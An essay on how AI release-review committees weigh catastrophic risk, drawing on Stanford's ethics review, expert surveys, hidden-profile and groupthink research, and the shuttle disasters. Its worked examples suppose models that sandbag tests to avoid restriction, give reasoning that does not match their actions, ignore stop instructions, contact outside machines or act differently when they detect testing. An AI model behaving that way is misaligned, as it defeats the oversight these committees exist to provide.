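Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review is closer to a real review committee. It examines proposals for AI research, and a large university funding programme withholds grant money until the review is complete. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year, when the review considered six large proposals and 35 small ones. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, later drew on five years of experience with the review to advise the US National Science Foundation.

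Panel members came from anthropology, communication, computer science, history, management science and engineering, medicine, philosophy, political science and sociology. At least two of them read each proposal, one from its broad field and one with a different perspective. They rated their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel met to discuss the proposals with the highest ratings.

In the reviews of the small grants, the panel's most common concerns were harm to minority groups, whether the research plan included a diverse range of affected people, dual use (the possibility that somebody will use beneficial research to cause harm) and who was represented in the data. The focus on social problems could be the result of having a panel full of social scientists, or it could come from the application questions. The instructions asked applicants about marginalised groups, bias and the people represented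 in training data, and panel members used the same questions to judge the answers. Separating the two effects would require a second panel from another profession, such as security engineers, to review the same proposals.

The individual cases don't fit a simple link between reviewers' professions and the risks they notice either. One team wanted to build AI tutors and reward them for keeping students engaged over the long term. The panel asked whether such a tutor would concentrate on the students who were easiest to keep and neglect those most likely to drop out, who are often from poorer families. Alignment researchers look for this kind of fault in a system's objective, but the panel raised it as a question about inequality.

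In another case, earth scientists and computer scientists proposing models for analysing remote-sensing data themselves pointed out that authoritarian states might use the models for mass surveillance. They argued that the extra risk was small because such states could already collect the data they needed. The panel commented that their argument assumed such states would find other data more attractive, and that naming a possible misuse does nothing to prevent it, but recommended the project without asking for a reply. According to Bernstein and colleagues, early applicants often named a risk and then played it down, so the organisers began to require a plan for reducing it.

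Professional background affected what members counted as an ethical problem. The panel discussed when poor research methods should qualify, and sociologists tend to include them because wrong conclusions can influence public policy. A committee's remit can matter even more. Under US rules, the boards that protect human research subjects should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", so even a board made up entirely of people who worry about catastrophe would have to leave it out of the review.

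### How far do experts disagree about catastrophe?

Differences between professions are easier to see when researchers ask directly about AI catastrophe. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.6 on the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. Safety researchers also firmly rejected the idea that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, averaging 1.3, while both other groups were near the middle of the scale.

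The groups differed less on whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks at all, and even the industry group averaged 3.7. Many respondents who thought the danger was exaggerated apparently still wanted someone to look into it.

Familiarity with the subject also mattered, though less than the averages might suggest. Most respondents (63%) had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. People who knew the idea well were less likely to think that others overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Safety researchers, in turn, knew slightly less than the others about some standard machine-learning concepts.

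The survey also included few safety researchers, the group that matters most here. They made up 9% of respondents, about ten people, and most came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted took part.

A much larger study avoids some of these problems but can't compare professions. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons, and could change their answers. If companies and governments took no new measures, the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe (more than a million deaths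 or more than $100 billion in losses) within five years.

The experts judged the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so no outsiders rated the same risks for comparison. Saeri and colleagues warn that people may be especially worried about their own subject, and that those who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts. But specialists don't always consider their own subject the most dangerous. When everybody could choose three top concerns from the whole list, people's overreliance on AI came eighth, but the experts who claimed knowledge of that subject had ranked it only twentieth for severity.

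Forecasters have given much lower figures. Saeri and colleagues cite an estimate of roughly 3% for human extinction from AI this century. It comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting project whose results Karger and colleagues published in 2023. Saeri and colleagues also note that superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) often think extreme outcomes much less likely than subject experts do. For an AI catastrophe by 2030, they report estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% from that tournament and a later project by Rosenberg and colleagues. The tournament set a far higher bar for a catastrophe, about 800 million deaths, so the definition explains part of the gap.

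These starting points could affect how a reviewer reads a test result. Suppose one reviewer begins with a 15% chance that a model is dangerous, the figure Christiano gave for a catastrophic loss of control within three years, and another begins with 0.35%. Both then see a strange result that is ten times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. By Bayes' rule, the first reviewer should now put the chance of danger at about 64% and the second at about 3%. Although they agree on how strong the evidence is, probably only the first wants to stop the release.

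The disagreement alone doesn't show whether safety researchers or superforecasters are right. Safety researchers may be more worried because they understand dangers that others have never studied, or because they have spent years among people who share their fears. Superforecasters have a good record on questions whose answers are now known, but no one has a record of predicting human extinction. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about subjects such as AI misalignment and dangerous capabilities, where there is no history to consult, than about subjects such as cybercrime. A committee of safety researchers would probably miss fewer novel catastrophic risks than a committee of sceptics, but it would probably also raise more false alarms. These surveys don't show whether missing fewer risks would justify the extra false alarms.

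### From one member to a whole committee

Even if profession strongly affected what each person noticed, a committee could still catch dangers that most of its members would miss. If five lawyers each had a 10% chance of recognising a certain danger, and their chances were independent, at least one of them would recognise it 41% of the time. But people with the same training may overlook the same things. In the worst case, the five lawyers would always recognise or miss the danger together, and the committee's chance would be only 10%. Replacing one lawyer with a security researcher who has a 70% chance would raise the committee's chance to at least 70%, however alike the other four are.

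These invented numbers show why it helps for members to have different blind spots, but only if one person's recognition is enough. Whether it is enough depends on how the committee combines its members' views. Starbuck and Mezias cite several studies in which the average of many people's perceptions was quite accurate although almost every individual was wrong. Averaging works when some people guess too high and others too low, but it works badly when only one member has seen a danger. If that member scores the danger at 5 out of 5 and four colleagues score it at 1, the average is 1.8, and the committee appears to have almost no concerns.

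Profession itself may have little effect. People who already worry about AI catastrophe may become alignment researchers because of that worry, while people who don't may build products instead. Field's survey recorded jobs and opinions at one time, so it can't show which came first. Field also asked participants to read one of four short texts, including an explanation of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and their opinions hardly changed. This would make sense if people's concerns mostly came before their careers, but the effect of a few minutes of reading is weak evidence about the effect of years of work.

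An alignment researcher is more likely to ask about loss of control, whether because of training or temperament, so the cause may not matter much to a company choosing between two candidates. It matters more if the company sends its existing lawyers and managers on an AI safety course instead, because they may learn the vocabulary without becoming any more inclined to look for the danger. If temperament is the cause, job titles are also less reliable, because the company decides which alignment researcher to appoint. If it picks the least worried one it can find, the committee will look more diverse than it is.

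## Why do groups fail to use a warning that one member holds?

A company can appoint a reviewer who recognises an unfamiliar danger and still release the dangerous model. The other members may never hear what that reviewer knows, may hear it but be unable to judge it, or may understand it but decide that it isn't proof. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how groups lose information, mostly by giving people invented decisions with a known best answer. The inquiries into two space shuttle disasters describe a different problem, in which engineers voiced their worry and managers went ahead anyway.

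### A release decision, fact by fact

Suppose three reviewers have to decide whether to release a model, and ten equally important facts bear on the decision. Four are reassuring: the model refused dangerous requests in the standard tests, its safeguards held up against attack, the previous version caused no serious trouble, and outside testers recommended release. All three reviewers have read these four facts in the same briefing. The other six are worrying, but each is known to only one reviewer, who learned it through their own job.

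| Reviewer | Reassuring facts known | Worrying facts known | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security researcher | 4 | 2 (the model contacted a computer outside the test network; part of a log is missing) | Release |
| Alignment researcher | 4 | 2 (the model did worse on a test when a high score would have restricted it; its written reasoning did not match its actions) | Release |
| Product manager | 4 | 2 (a trial customer's agent ignored an instruction to stop; engineers had switched off a monitor to save time) | Release |
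| All three together | 4 | 6 | Hold back |

The three reviewers all know the same four facts in favour of release, and each knows two facts against it that the others don't. Each therefore votes to release, and a unanimous vote from three different professions looks like good evidence that the model is safe. But together they know six reasons to hold the model back. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a situation in which everyone knows the facts that favour the wrong choice but the facts that favour the right one are scattered among the members.

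A little sharing isn't enough to reveal the better choice. Each reviewer lacks four of the worrying facts and would need to hear three of them to have more reasons to hold the model back than to release it. After hearing one, a reviewer would still have four reasons to release it and three to hold it back. After hearing two, the reviewer would have four of each.

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gave two reasons why groups seldom share that much. People tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer, and here all three reviewers prefer release. A fact is also more likely to come up if more people know it. Say each reviewer has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to only one reviewer then has a 40% chance of coming up, while a fact known to all three has about a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³). On average, the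 reviewers would mention 3.1 of the four reassuring facts and 2.4 of the six worrying ones, so the discussion would favour release even if nobody was arguing for a side.

A larger committee could make the imbalance worse. If six reviewers all knew the reassuring facts and each knew one worrying fact, they would mention an average of 3.8 reassuring facts but still only 2.4 worrying ones.

The briefing matters as much as the membership in this example. If the briefing had included three of the six worrying facts, and each reviewer had known one of the remaining three, the same reviewers would have begun undecided, with four facts on each side.

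### What happened when people tried it

Stasser and Titus tested their explanation on 228 university students, who met in groups of four to choose the best of three invented candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points and four bad ones, while the others had four of each. When every student read everything, 83% of the 18 groups chose the best candidate. In the other 38 groups, each student read all four of the best candidate's bad points but only two of the good ones, although the four members together had all eight. Only 18% of these groups chose the best candidate.

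The students knew that other members might have information they lacked, so ignorance of that possibility can't explain the result. When the information given to each student favoured the same inferior candidate, discussion even increased that candidate's support, from 61% of students to 75%. Seven groups with scattered information did choose the best candidate, and each had at least two members who favoured that candidate before the discussion.

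Many other researchers have repeated the experiment with different tasks. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies in a meta-analysis. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information, according to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. They also talked much more about the facts they had in common than about other facts.

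Board experience does not seem to prevent this failure. In *Quality of group decisions by board members*, Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021) gave a similar task to 141 supervisory and managing board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, who worked in groups of three to choose a manager from three candidates. Of the 42 groups that reached a decision, eight (19%) chose the best candidate, nearly the same share as among the students in the 1985 study. The board members were fairly confident, averaging 5.0 on a seven-point scale, and the groups that chose the best candidate were no more confident than the others. A committee's confidence in its discussion is therefore poor evidence that the discussion was good.

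In that experiment the researchers decided who knew what. In *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*, Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons instead let senior business executives look up information about job candidates for themselves. The executives still mentioned facts that everyone had found more often than those only one person had found, though apparently for different reasons from the groups in laboratory studies. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, found that paying groups for the right choice did not help them find it, which suggests that the problem is not simply a lack of effort.

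Groups seem more likely to use a clue that one member holds when they believe the task has a definite answer. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, Stasser and Stewart (1992) gave groups of students a murder mystery with the clues divided among them. Of the groups that believed they had enough evidence to solve the case, 67% named the right suspect, compared with 35% of those that believed the evidence was insufficient and that they had to make a judgement. People probably keep looking for the missing clue when they expect a definite answer, and settle for agreement when they expect to make a judgement. A release decision about an unfamiliar danger feels much more like a judgement, since no test will confirm that the reviewers have found the answer.

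Companies could also ask groups of AI agents to review the evidence, but that alone would not remove the problem. *Consilience* (2026) reports that groups of language models reproduce many of the same failures, and describes 65 hidden-profile tasks that Li, Naito and Shirado built in 2025 to test such groups.

Apart from the study of executives, these experiments are limited because the researchers designed the tasks so that the facts everyone knew would mislead people. In ordinary decisions, the shared facts often support the right choice, and a group that concentrates on them saves time without doing harm. Nobody has measured how often a real release decision has a hidden profile. One is more likely when test results reach reviewers through separate departments than when all the reviewers read the same full report.

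### Does it help to know who the experts are?

Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995), in *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion*, tested a simple remedy with groups of three who read a murder mystery. Each member had extra clues about a particular suspect. When the researchers told the whole group who knew more about which suspect, the groups mentioned more of the clues that only one member had and were more likely to name the murderer. Telling each member privately about their own speciality did not help in these ways.

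A review committee's only biologist may know that she is the only one. If the whole committee is told, the lawyer also knows to ask her about the laboratory results and not to move on until she has answered. Job titles help with this to some extent, since everybody can guess what the head of cybersecurity knows. They are less useful for a danger that doesn't belong to any department. For example, if nobody is responsible for the risk that a model hides its abilities, the committee won't know whom to ask about it.

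Naming experts can also make a group share less information. Toma and colleagues (2012) gave a hidden-profile task to groups of three, told some groups to cooperate and others to compete, and assigned expert roles in some of each. Assigning experts led cooperating groups to share more of the information scattered among their members, but led competing groups to share less. A committee on which the research and product departments are fighting over a launch date may be closer to the competing groups, and its experts might withhold their best evidence.

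Members who know each other can still think independently. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, compared groups of strangers with groups in which some or all of the members knew each other. Strangers did best when everyone had all the clues. When the important clues were split among the members, groups that included people who knew each other did better, because they pooled what they knew, while strangers tended just to add up their opinions. This is a reason not to replace a whole committee every year to keep it fresh.

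### When nobody else can check the claim

In the worked example, everyone understood every fact equally well. Real reviewers often face expertise asymmetry, where one or a few members understand a danger that the others cannot judge for themselves. The alignment researcher might say that the model's written reasoning did not match its actions, and that this one fact should outweigh all four reassuring ones. The product manager would then know the fact but could not tell how much it matters.

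Listeners in this position can't rely on the evidence, so they judge the claim partly by whether anyone else can confirm it. The National Communication Association explains that people respond less enthusiastically to a fact they hear secondhand and can't validate, and the person who mentioned it may then not repeat it. People who mention facts the others already know seem more competent and have more influence, so an expert who wants the group's respect has a reason to talk about what everyone already understands.

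Repetition also makes facts more persuasive. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes part of the problem to people's failure to discount repeated information. If three reviewers each say that the standard tests went well, the committee may treat one piece of evidence as three.

People also rely on confidence, which works well when they have similar ability. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* discusses experiments in which two people judged something they had briefly seen on a screen and then made a joint decision. Pairs of similar ability did better together than either person did alone, but pairs of very different ability did worse than their better member. Bahrami and colleagues reported this effect in 2010 and explained it with a model in which the pair goes along with whoever is more confident. If *a* and *b* are the two people's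 abilities, the pair's ability is (*a* + *b*)/√2. Two people with an ability of 1 would reach 1.41 together. If one has an ability of 1 and the other only 0.3, they would reach 0.92, which is worse than the better one alone. Under this model, a pair gains only if the weaker member is more than about 41% as good as the stronger one.

Judging faint images is very different from judging a language model, so the 41% may not apply to committees. But the same thing could happen when a lawyer is quite sure that a strange result is a glitch and a researcher is quite sure that it isn't. If the committee treats their confidence as equally informative, adding the lawyer's opinion makes the decision worse.

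The evidence that rank affects who speaks is clearer than the evidence that it affects who gets believed. People whom the group already considers capable, such as leaders, experts and high-status members, have less need to impress anyone and so bring up more of the facts that only they know, according to *The Collective Preference for Shared Information*. Nembhard and Edmondson's *Making It Safe* (2006), a survey of staff in 23 newborn intensive care units, found a similar pattern. Doctors felt safer speaking up than nurses did, and nurses felt safer than respiratory therapists. Rank made less difference in units whose leaders invited and appreciated other people's contributions.

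A more recent experiment separated the effect of rank from that of being new. In a study by Phlegar, del Rosario, Dumitru and West (2026), reported by Silicon Canals, two people chatted online for five minutes before a third joined them to choose a pilot from four applicants. One member had information showing that the applicant who seemed least promising was actually the best. When that member was one of the original pair, 28.7% of teams chose correctly, compared with 15% when it was the newcomer. Telling the team how the informed member had scored on a test of insight made less difference. Teams chose correctly 23.5% of the time when told the score was good and 16.0% when told it was bad, and the study was too small to rule out chance as the reason for this gap.

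If five minutes of chat can turn people into insiders, a safety expert who joins a long-standing committee may start at a real disadvantage. Unlike the newcomers in the experiment, though, the expert would have a title and more than ten minutes to make the case.

The other members shouldn't simply believe the expert. Experts can be wrong, and specialists in AI safety may raise many false alarms, so the lawyer is right to ask for evidence. But if the lawyer accepts only evidence that he or she can understand, the lawyer is likely to reject a warning about an unfamiliar danger even when the expert is right.

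### Groupthink

The Yale psychologist Irving Janis thought that groups also silence doubts they could have understood. In 1972 he used the word "groupthink" for what happens when members of a close group want agreement so much that they stop examining their choices realistically. His best-known example was the American decision to support the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. President Kennedy's advisers later wondered how they could have approved the plan.

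In Janis's model, groupthink arises in cohesive groups, whose members value belonging to them. It is more likely if the group is isolated from outsiders, its members have similar backgrounds, its leader pushes a preferred option, and it has no methodical way of examining alternatives. Stress also makes groupthink more likely, especially when members have recently failed at something or see no better option than the leader's.

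In Janis's theory, these conditions produce eight symptoms. Members think they can't fail, take their own morality for granted, explain away warnings and look down on their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, mistake silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who objects, and some shield the leader from unwelcome information. According to The Psychologist's summary of Janis's list of defects, the group then considers only a few options, makes little use of experts and has no plan for failure.

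Janis's remedies were mostly procedural. He advised leaders to keep their own preferences quiet at the start and to ask every member to look for objections. He also recommended having separate groups work on the same question. Members should discuss it with trusted colleagues outside the group, invite experts to challenge the group, appoint a devil's advocate, and meet again after reaching a decision to raise any remaining doubts.

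Janis's account of how a committee goes wrong is persuasive, but he built it from historical cases he chose himself. A historian who knows that a decision ended in disaster can easily find signs of bad discussion. Testing the account requires comparing groups that had the conditions that supposedly cause the failure with groups that did not, and such tests have had mixed results.

Support is strongest for Janis's claim about leaders. In an experiment by Leana (1985), groups whose leaders promoted their own solution discussed fewer alternatives. Contrary to Janis's prediction about cohesion, members of the less cohesive groups kept more information to themselves. This fits Gruenfeld and colleagues' finding that familiarity can help people pool what they know.

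*Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, 1992) found that groups made poor decisions when researchers gave them labels to make them feel more united and also threatened the members' self-esteem. These groups did better if the researchers gave them an excuse for failure beforehand, which suggests that members had been trying to protect the group's image. An AI company's safety committee could face the same kind of threat just after approving a model that caused trouble.

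Archival studies, which use historical records of real decisions, have found similar results. Tetlock and colleagues (1992) had people rate accounts of ten political decisions using a standard set of descriptions. The ratings broadly matched Janis's judgments about which groups had suffered from groupthink. Poor procedures and leadership predicted symptoms of groupthink, but cohesion and stressful circumstances did not. However, the ratings depended on accounts by historians, who knew how the decisions had turned out.

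Reviewers of groupthink research disagree about how much of the theory to keep. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, found only a small body of evidence but considered the theory a useful source of ideas. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, noted that studies rarely found the full pattern that Janis described. Fuller and Aldag (1998), in *Organizational Tonypandy*, called the whole experience with groupthink "an unfortunate episode" in research on group problem solving. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables.

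For a review committee, a leader who announces a preference before the others have spoken is more worrying than friendliness among members. The concern is greater when the leader also makes the decision, as the chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does. This conclusion is narrower than Janis's theory, since a friendly committee isn't necessarily a bad one.

### Challenger and Columbia

Before two of NASA's worst accidents, people who understood the danger warned at least some of their colleagues. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the rubber rings in the rockets' joints would be too stiff to seal properly in freezing weather. Roger Boisjoly, one of the company's leading experts on the seals, was among those who argued against the launch.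 Thiokol first recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest previous flight.

NASA's managers on the call challenged the evidence. Some seal damage had also occurred on a warm day, and the engineers could not calculate the temperature at which a seal would fail. Thiokol asked for a break to talk privately. One of its executives told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers then approved the launch without asking the engineers to vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

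The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, concluded in 1986 that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer. It also described how poorly the evidence had been assembled. The engineers' charts left out the flights without damage. Across all the flights, seals had shown heat damage on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above, but on all four at 63°F or below. The records contained this information, but nobody on the call had put it together. The officials who gave final approval for the launch did not know about the argument.

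Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's left wing during launch. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the team assessing the damage, wanted photographs of the wing in orbit. Mission managers asked whether anyone had a firm requirement for the pictures. The engineers could hardly show that they needed the pictures without knowing how bad the damage was, and they needed the pictures to find that out. Rocha wrote an email saying that refusing the pictures was wrong and close to irresponsible, but he didn't send it to the managers because he was reluctant to go over his superiors' heads. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, and all seven astronauts died.

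Boisjoly and Rocha both had expert knowledge but little authority. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), the engineers also had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA should have required proof that it was safe. Boisjoly had told the Challenger inquiry that engineers faced much the same demand the night before that shuttle's launch.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known alternative to the groupthink explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, NASA and Thiokol first saw damage to the seals years before the launch, studied it and judged the risk acceptable. As later flights returned safely with similar or slightly worse damage, the engineers and managers gradually came to accept more damage as normal, which Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance". Each step followed official procedures and seemed reasonable to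 the people who took it, including, for a long time, the engineers who later objected.

Vaughan argued that a desire for agreement was not needed to explain how the call ended. The 34 participants, spread across three places, were hardly the small, close group that Janis described, and they argued openly. The managers rejected the engineers' case because NASA normally required numbers, and the engineers' strongest reasons were observations and a sense that something was wrong. Esser and Lindoerfer (1989), however, searched the Rogers Commission's report for signs of groupthink and found that they became more common in the last day before the launch.

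There was certainly pressure that night, and Vaughan's account allows for it. The disagreement matters because the two explanations call for different remedies. A stubborn outsider might have saved the crew if the engineers failed because people wanted to agree, but if they failed because their kind of evidence did not count, NASA's managers would have asked the outsider for numbers too. Vaughan's explanation seems stronger for Challenger, since the objections were loud and everyone on the call heard them.

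An AI company could develop similar habits. If its models sometimes get past the controls on a test and do no damage, staff may come to treat this as an ordinary fault. Each new case would look much like the last, and an alarmed reviewer would have to explain why this one was different.

### What could new members fix?

Adding a second person who understands the danger to a committee seems more promising than finding a single brilliant one. In the experiment by Coffeng and colleagues, only two of the 16 groups in which one member initially favoured the best candidate chose that candidate, compared with five of the seven groups in which two members did. If the number of supporters made no difference, a gap that large would occur about 1% of the time. However, the researchers did not control how many supporters each group had, so groups with two may also have had members with better memories.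 Two supporters were also a majority in these groups of three, while two alignment researchers on a committee of nine would still have seven people to persuade.

New members can also bring rank if the company appoints a senior expert whom the others would hesitate to ignore. But adding a safety post alone may achieve little. Nobody invited a safety representative to the call about Challenger. Safety staff did attend the important meetings about Columbia, but the investigators found that they had hardly spoken.

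Changing a committee's members does little if the discussion never brings together the information they hold. A company can give every reviewer the full test results, tell them all who is responsible for which subject and collect written concerns before anyone discusses the release. A discussion technique alone is unlikely to help much. In the Dutch experiment, half of the groups had to argue for assigned candidates or list every candidate's strengths and weaknesses. Three of these 21 groups chose the best candidate, compared with five of the 21 that talked freely, although the groups with a technique felt that they had weighed the options better. All the groups worked from memory, because the researchers had collected the information sheets. Reviewers who can keep their documents open should do better.

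Committees also need rules that change the standard of proof, either by letting a few worried members stop a release or by requiring the product team to prove the model safe. Either rule would cause more false alarms, but adding another expert would not have been enough to stop the Challenger launch. Boisjoly's colleague Arnie Thompson, who also knew the seals well, argued against the launch on the same call, and the managers wanted the same proof from both of them.

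## When does review shrink to legal and reputational risk?

A review committee can end up discussing who would be blamed for a harm instead of the harm itself. On the night before the Challenger launch, by contrast, engineers and managers did argue about whether the shuttle was safe to fly. Committees are most likely to focus on blame when their members answer for lawsuits or headlines. A company lawyer, for example, will be asked why they missed a privacy breach, but isn't expected to foresee a disaster without precedent.

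### From harm to blame

*The Risk Management of Everything* (Power, 2004) described this problem among auditors. The primary risk in an audit is that a company's accounts are seriously wrong. Auditors were increasingly also thinking about a secondary risk, that they themselves would lose money or reputation. For an AI review committee, the primary risk is the harm itself, and the secondary risk is that the reviewer or the company gets the blame.

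A committee member may be more likely to be blamed for a small danger than for a large one. To use invented numbers, suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a privacy breach that costs people $10 million, and a 1% chance of causing an unprecedented disaster that costs $10 billion. On average, the disaster costs 100 times as much ($100 million compared with $1 million). But suppose the committee's lawyer has a 90% chance of being blamed if the breach happens, and only a 10% chance of being blamed for a disaster nobody predicted. The lawyer's overall chance of blame is then 9% for the breach and 0.1% for the disaster, so a lawyer who wants to avoid blame could have 90 times as much reason to worry about the smaller danger.

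A committee's habits can become fixed in its review form. Say a company loses a lawsuit because its hiring tool rejected older applicants, and the committee sensibly adds a question about age discrimination to the form. Ten years later the form has 60 questions, most of which began as complaints, and a particular department is responsible for each answer.

An engineer then finds that a new model behaves differently when it seems to detect that it is being tested. The privacy officer says this involves no personal data, the lawyer says it breaks no law, and the security officer says nobody has broken in. All three are right about their own part of the form, but no one is responsible for finding out what the behaviour means.

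A complete form also protects the people who filled it in. Power argued that as companies add internal controls, staff worry more about appearing not to comply and have less time for the original danger. In one of his examples, people writing university references had become so cautious that their letters contained very little information, and employers began paying consultants to investigate applicants instead.

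Fear of blame can also cause false alarms. Power mentioned predictions that British accountants and lawyers would flood the authorities with reports of possible money laundering to protect themselves. An AI committee with the same incentives might hold up a harmless product over a remote chance of a lawsuit but approve a model with a strange result that nobody can name.

Power's evidence was thin. He gave the argument in a lecture that began with his impressions from 20 years of accountancy magazines, and he did not measure how much time anyone spent avoiding blame. He considered the objection that if a company's most valuable asset is its good name, protecting that name is part of its main business. He answered that individual employees still have their own blame to avoid. Power, Scheytt and colleagues (2009) later went further, arguing in *Reputational risk as a logic of organizing in late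 modernity* that reputational risk shapes what organisations pay attention to in general.

### How a legal duty becomes a procedure

Stricter laws may not be enough, because companies have a lot of influence over what a law means in practice. Edelman (2016), a sociologist of law, studied American rules against workplace discrimination in *Working Law*. Those rules are broad and ambiguous, so managers have to decide how to comply. They write policies, set up grievance procedures and run training courses. Edelman argued that many of these measures are largely symbolic and leave the discrimination in place.

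A judge deciding whether an employer was fair may then look at whether it had a policy and a training programme, so the procedure that managers invented to show compliance becomes part of what the law counts as compliance.

Something similar could happen with a law that requires companies to assess catastrophic risk. A company might respond with a committee, a template and a schedule of meetings. If a regulator checks only that the committee met and completed the template, the company has no legal reason to ask whether the template covers the right dangers. This is speculation, because laws on catastrophic AI risk are too new for anyone to have done a study like Edelman's.

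Procedures can also do good. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's theory, argues that managers do not always do harm when they translate law into their own terms. A grievance procedure gives some workers a new way to complain, and their complaints can reveal where the procedure fails. Reviewers of a catastrophic risk can't learn from victims' complaints in this way before the catastrophe happens.

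### Ethics boards for research on people

The best-studied review committees are institutional review boards, which American universities and hospitals use to approve research on human subjects. Unlike most AI companies, these institutions must follow published federal rules about membership. A board must have at least five members from varied backgrounds, including at least one scientist, one non-scientist, and one person with no other connection to the institution. The last two can be the same person. Members may not review projects in which they have a conflict of interest, and a full meeting can approve research only if a non-scientist is present.

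Laura Stark, a historian and sociologist, observed three such boards for *Behind Closed Doors* (2012). Members often decided how to treat a new study by recalling how they had treated an earlier one, which Stark called using "local precedents". This made each board's decisions fairly consistent, though two boards could treat the same study differently. Members seldom knew the researchers well, so they also judged them by their paperwork, taking spelling mistakes and careless forms as a sign that a researcher might be careless with people too.

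Precedents help a board review the tenth study of the same drug. They are less reliable when a danger is unlike anything the board has discussed, because the closest precedent may concern something that only looks similar. Even a well-written application gives the board little information about such a danger.

In *Bureaucratic Ethics* (2010), a review of research on these boards, Carol Heimer and JuLeigh Petty described how ethical questions had largely become questions of regulation, with professional administrators, standard forms and compulsory training. Robert Klitzman interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members for *The Ethics Police?* (2015), and one pressure they described was the fear of a federal audit. An auditor can check whether the minutes are complete much more easily than whether a board thought carefully about a risk.

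A death at Johns Hopkins University in 2001 shows that a review board with medical expertise can still miss a medical risk. Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer in an asthma study, died after inhaling a drug called hexamethonium. Articles from the 1950s had linked the drug to lung damage, but the researchers had not found them and the board had not asked for more evidence that the drug was safe. Federal officials suspended most of the university's government-funded research on people for several days. They criticised the board for missing published evidence and for reviewing most new projects without discussing each one at a full meeting. The board had enough doctors, but it had too little time and nobody was assigned to look for the old articles.

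None of this proves that the boards fail overall. Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 studies of the boards in 2011 and found plenty of evidence that boards differ in their decisions, but almost none on whether they protect people. The boards may have prevented many injuries that nobody can count.

Much AI research never reaches these boards. The federal rules cover studies in which researchers interact with living people or use identifiable private information about them. Jacob Metcalf and Kate Crawford pointed out in *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?* (2016) that work on public datasets usually falls outside this definition, even when the results can harm people. Research on a model that might help someone build a weapon also falls outside it, unless the researchers test the model on volunteers. When a study does reach a board, the rule against considering long-range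 effects still applies.

Boards outside the United States have also had trouble with AI studies. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had language models post comments under invented identities in a Reddit forum to see whether they could change people's minds. The university's ethics committee had called the project exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The committee noticed the familiar problems of consent and rule-breaking, but its advice was not binding, and the researchers did not tell forum users until the experiment was over.

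### Who governs AI in ordinary companies?

Most companies use AI systems that somebody else built, and their committees deal mainly with privacy, security and the law. IAPP (2025), an association of privacy professionals, asked organisations which departments had taken on, or would take on, extra AI governance work. It also reported which department had the main responsibility on its page about the survey.

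| Department | Extra responsibility for AI governance | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 57% | 22% |
| Legal (and compliance, in the last column) | 55% | 22% |
| Information technology | 52% | 17% |
| Data governance | 44% | 10% |
| Ethics | 35% | 6% |

Security departments came third for extra responsibility, at 53%, while product development was at only 25%. An association of privacy professionals probably reaches many organisations with strong privacy departments, so the figures may exaggerate those departments' role. The figures still suggest that privacy officers and lawyers often lead the work and ethicists rarely do.

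In a survey of 130 executives at large companies by the business research group The Conference Board, 52% said their company had a central AI council, steering committee or similar body, and 12% said it had no formal coordination (Morrison, *AI Governance*, 2026). Asked in the same survey which AI risks mattered most to their company, 58% named cybersecurity and data breaches, 33% privacy, 28% problems with putting AI into use and 27% legal liability (The Conference Board, 2026).

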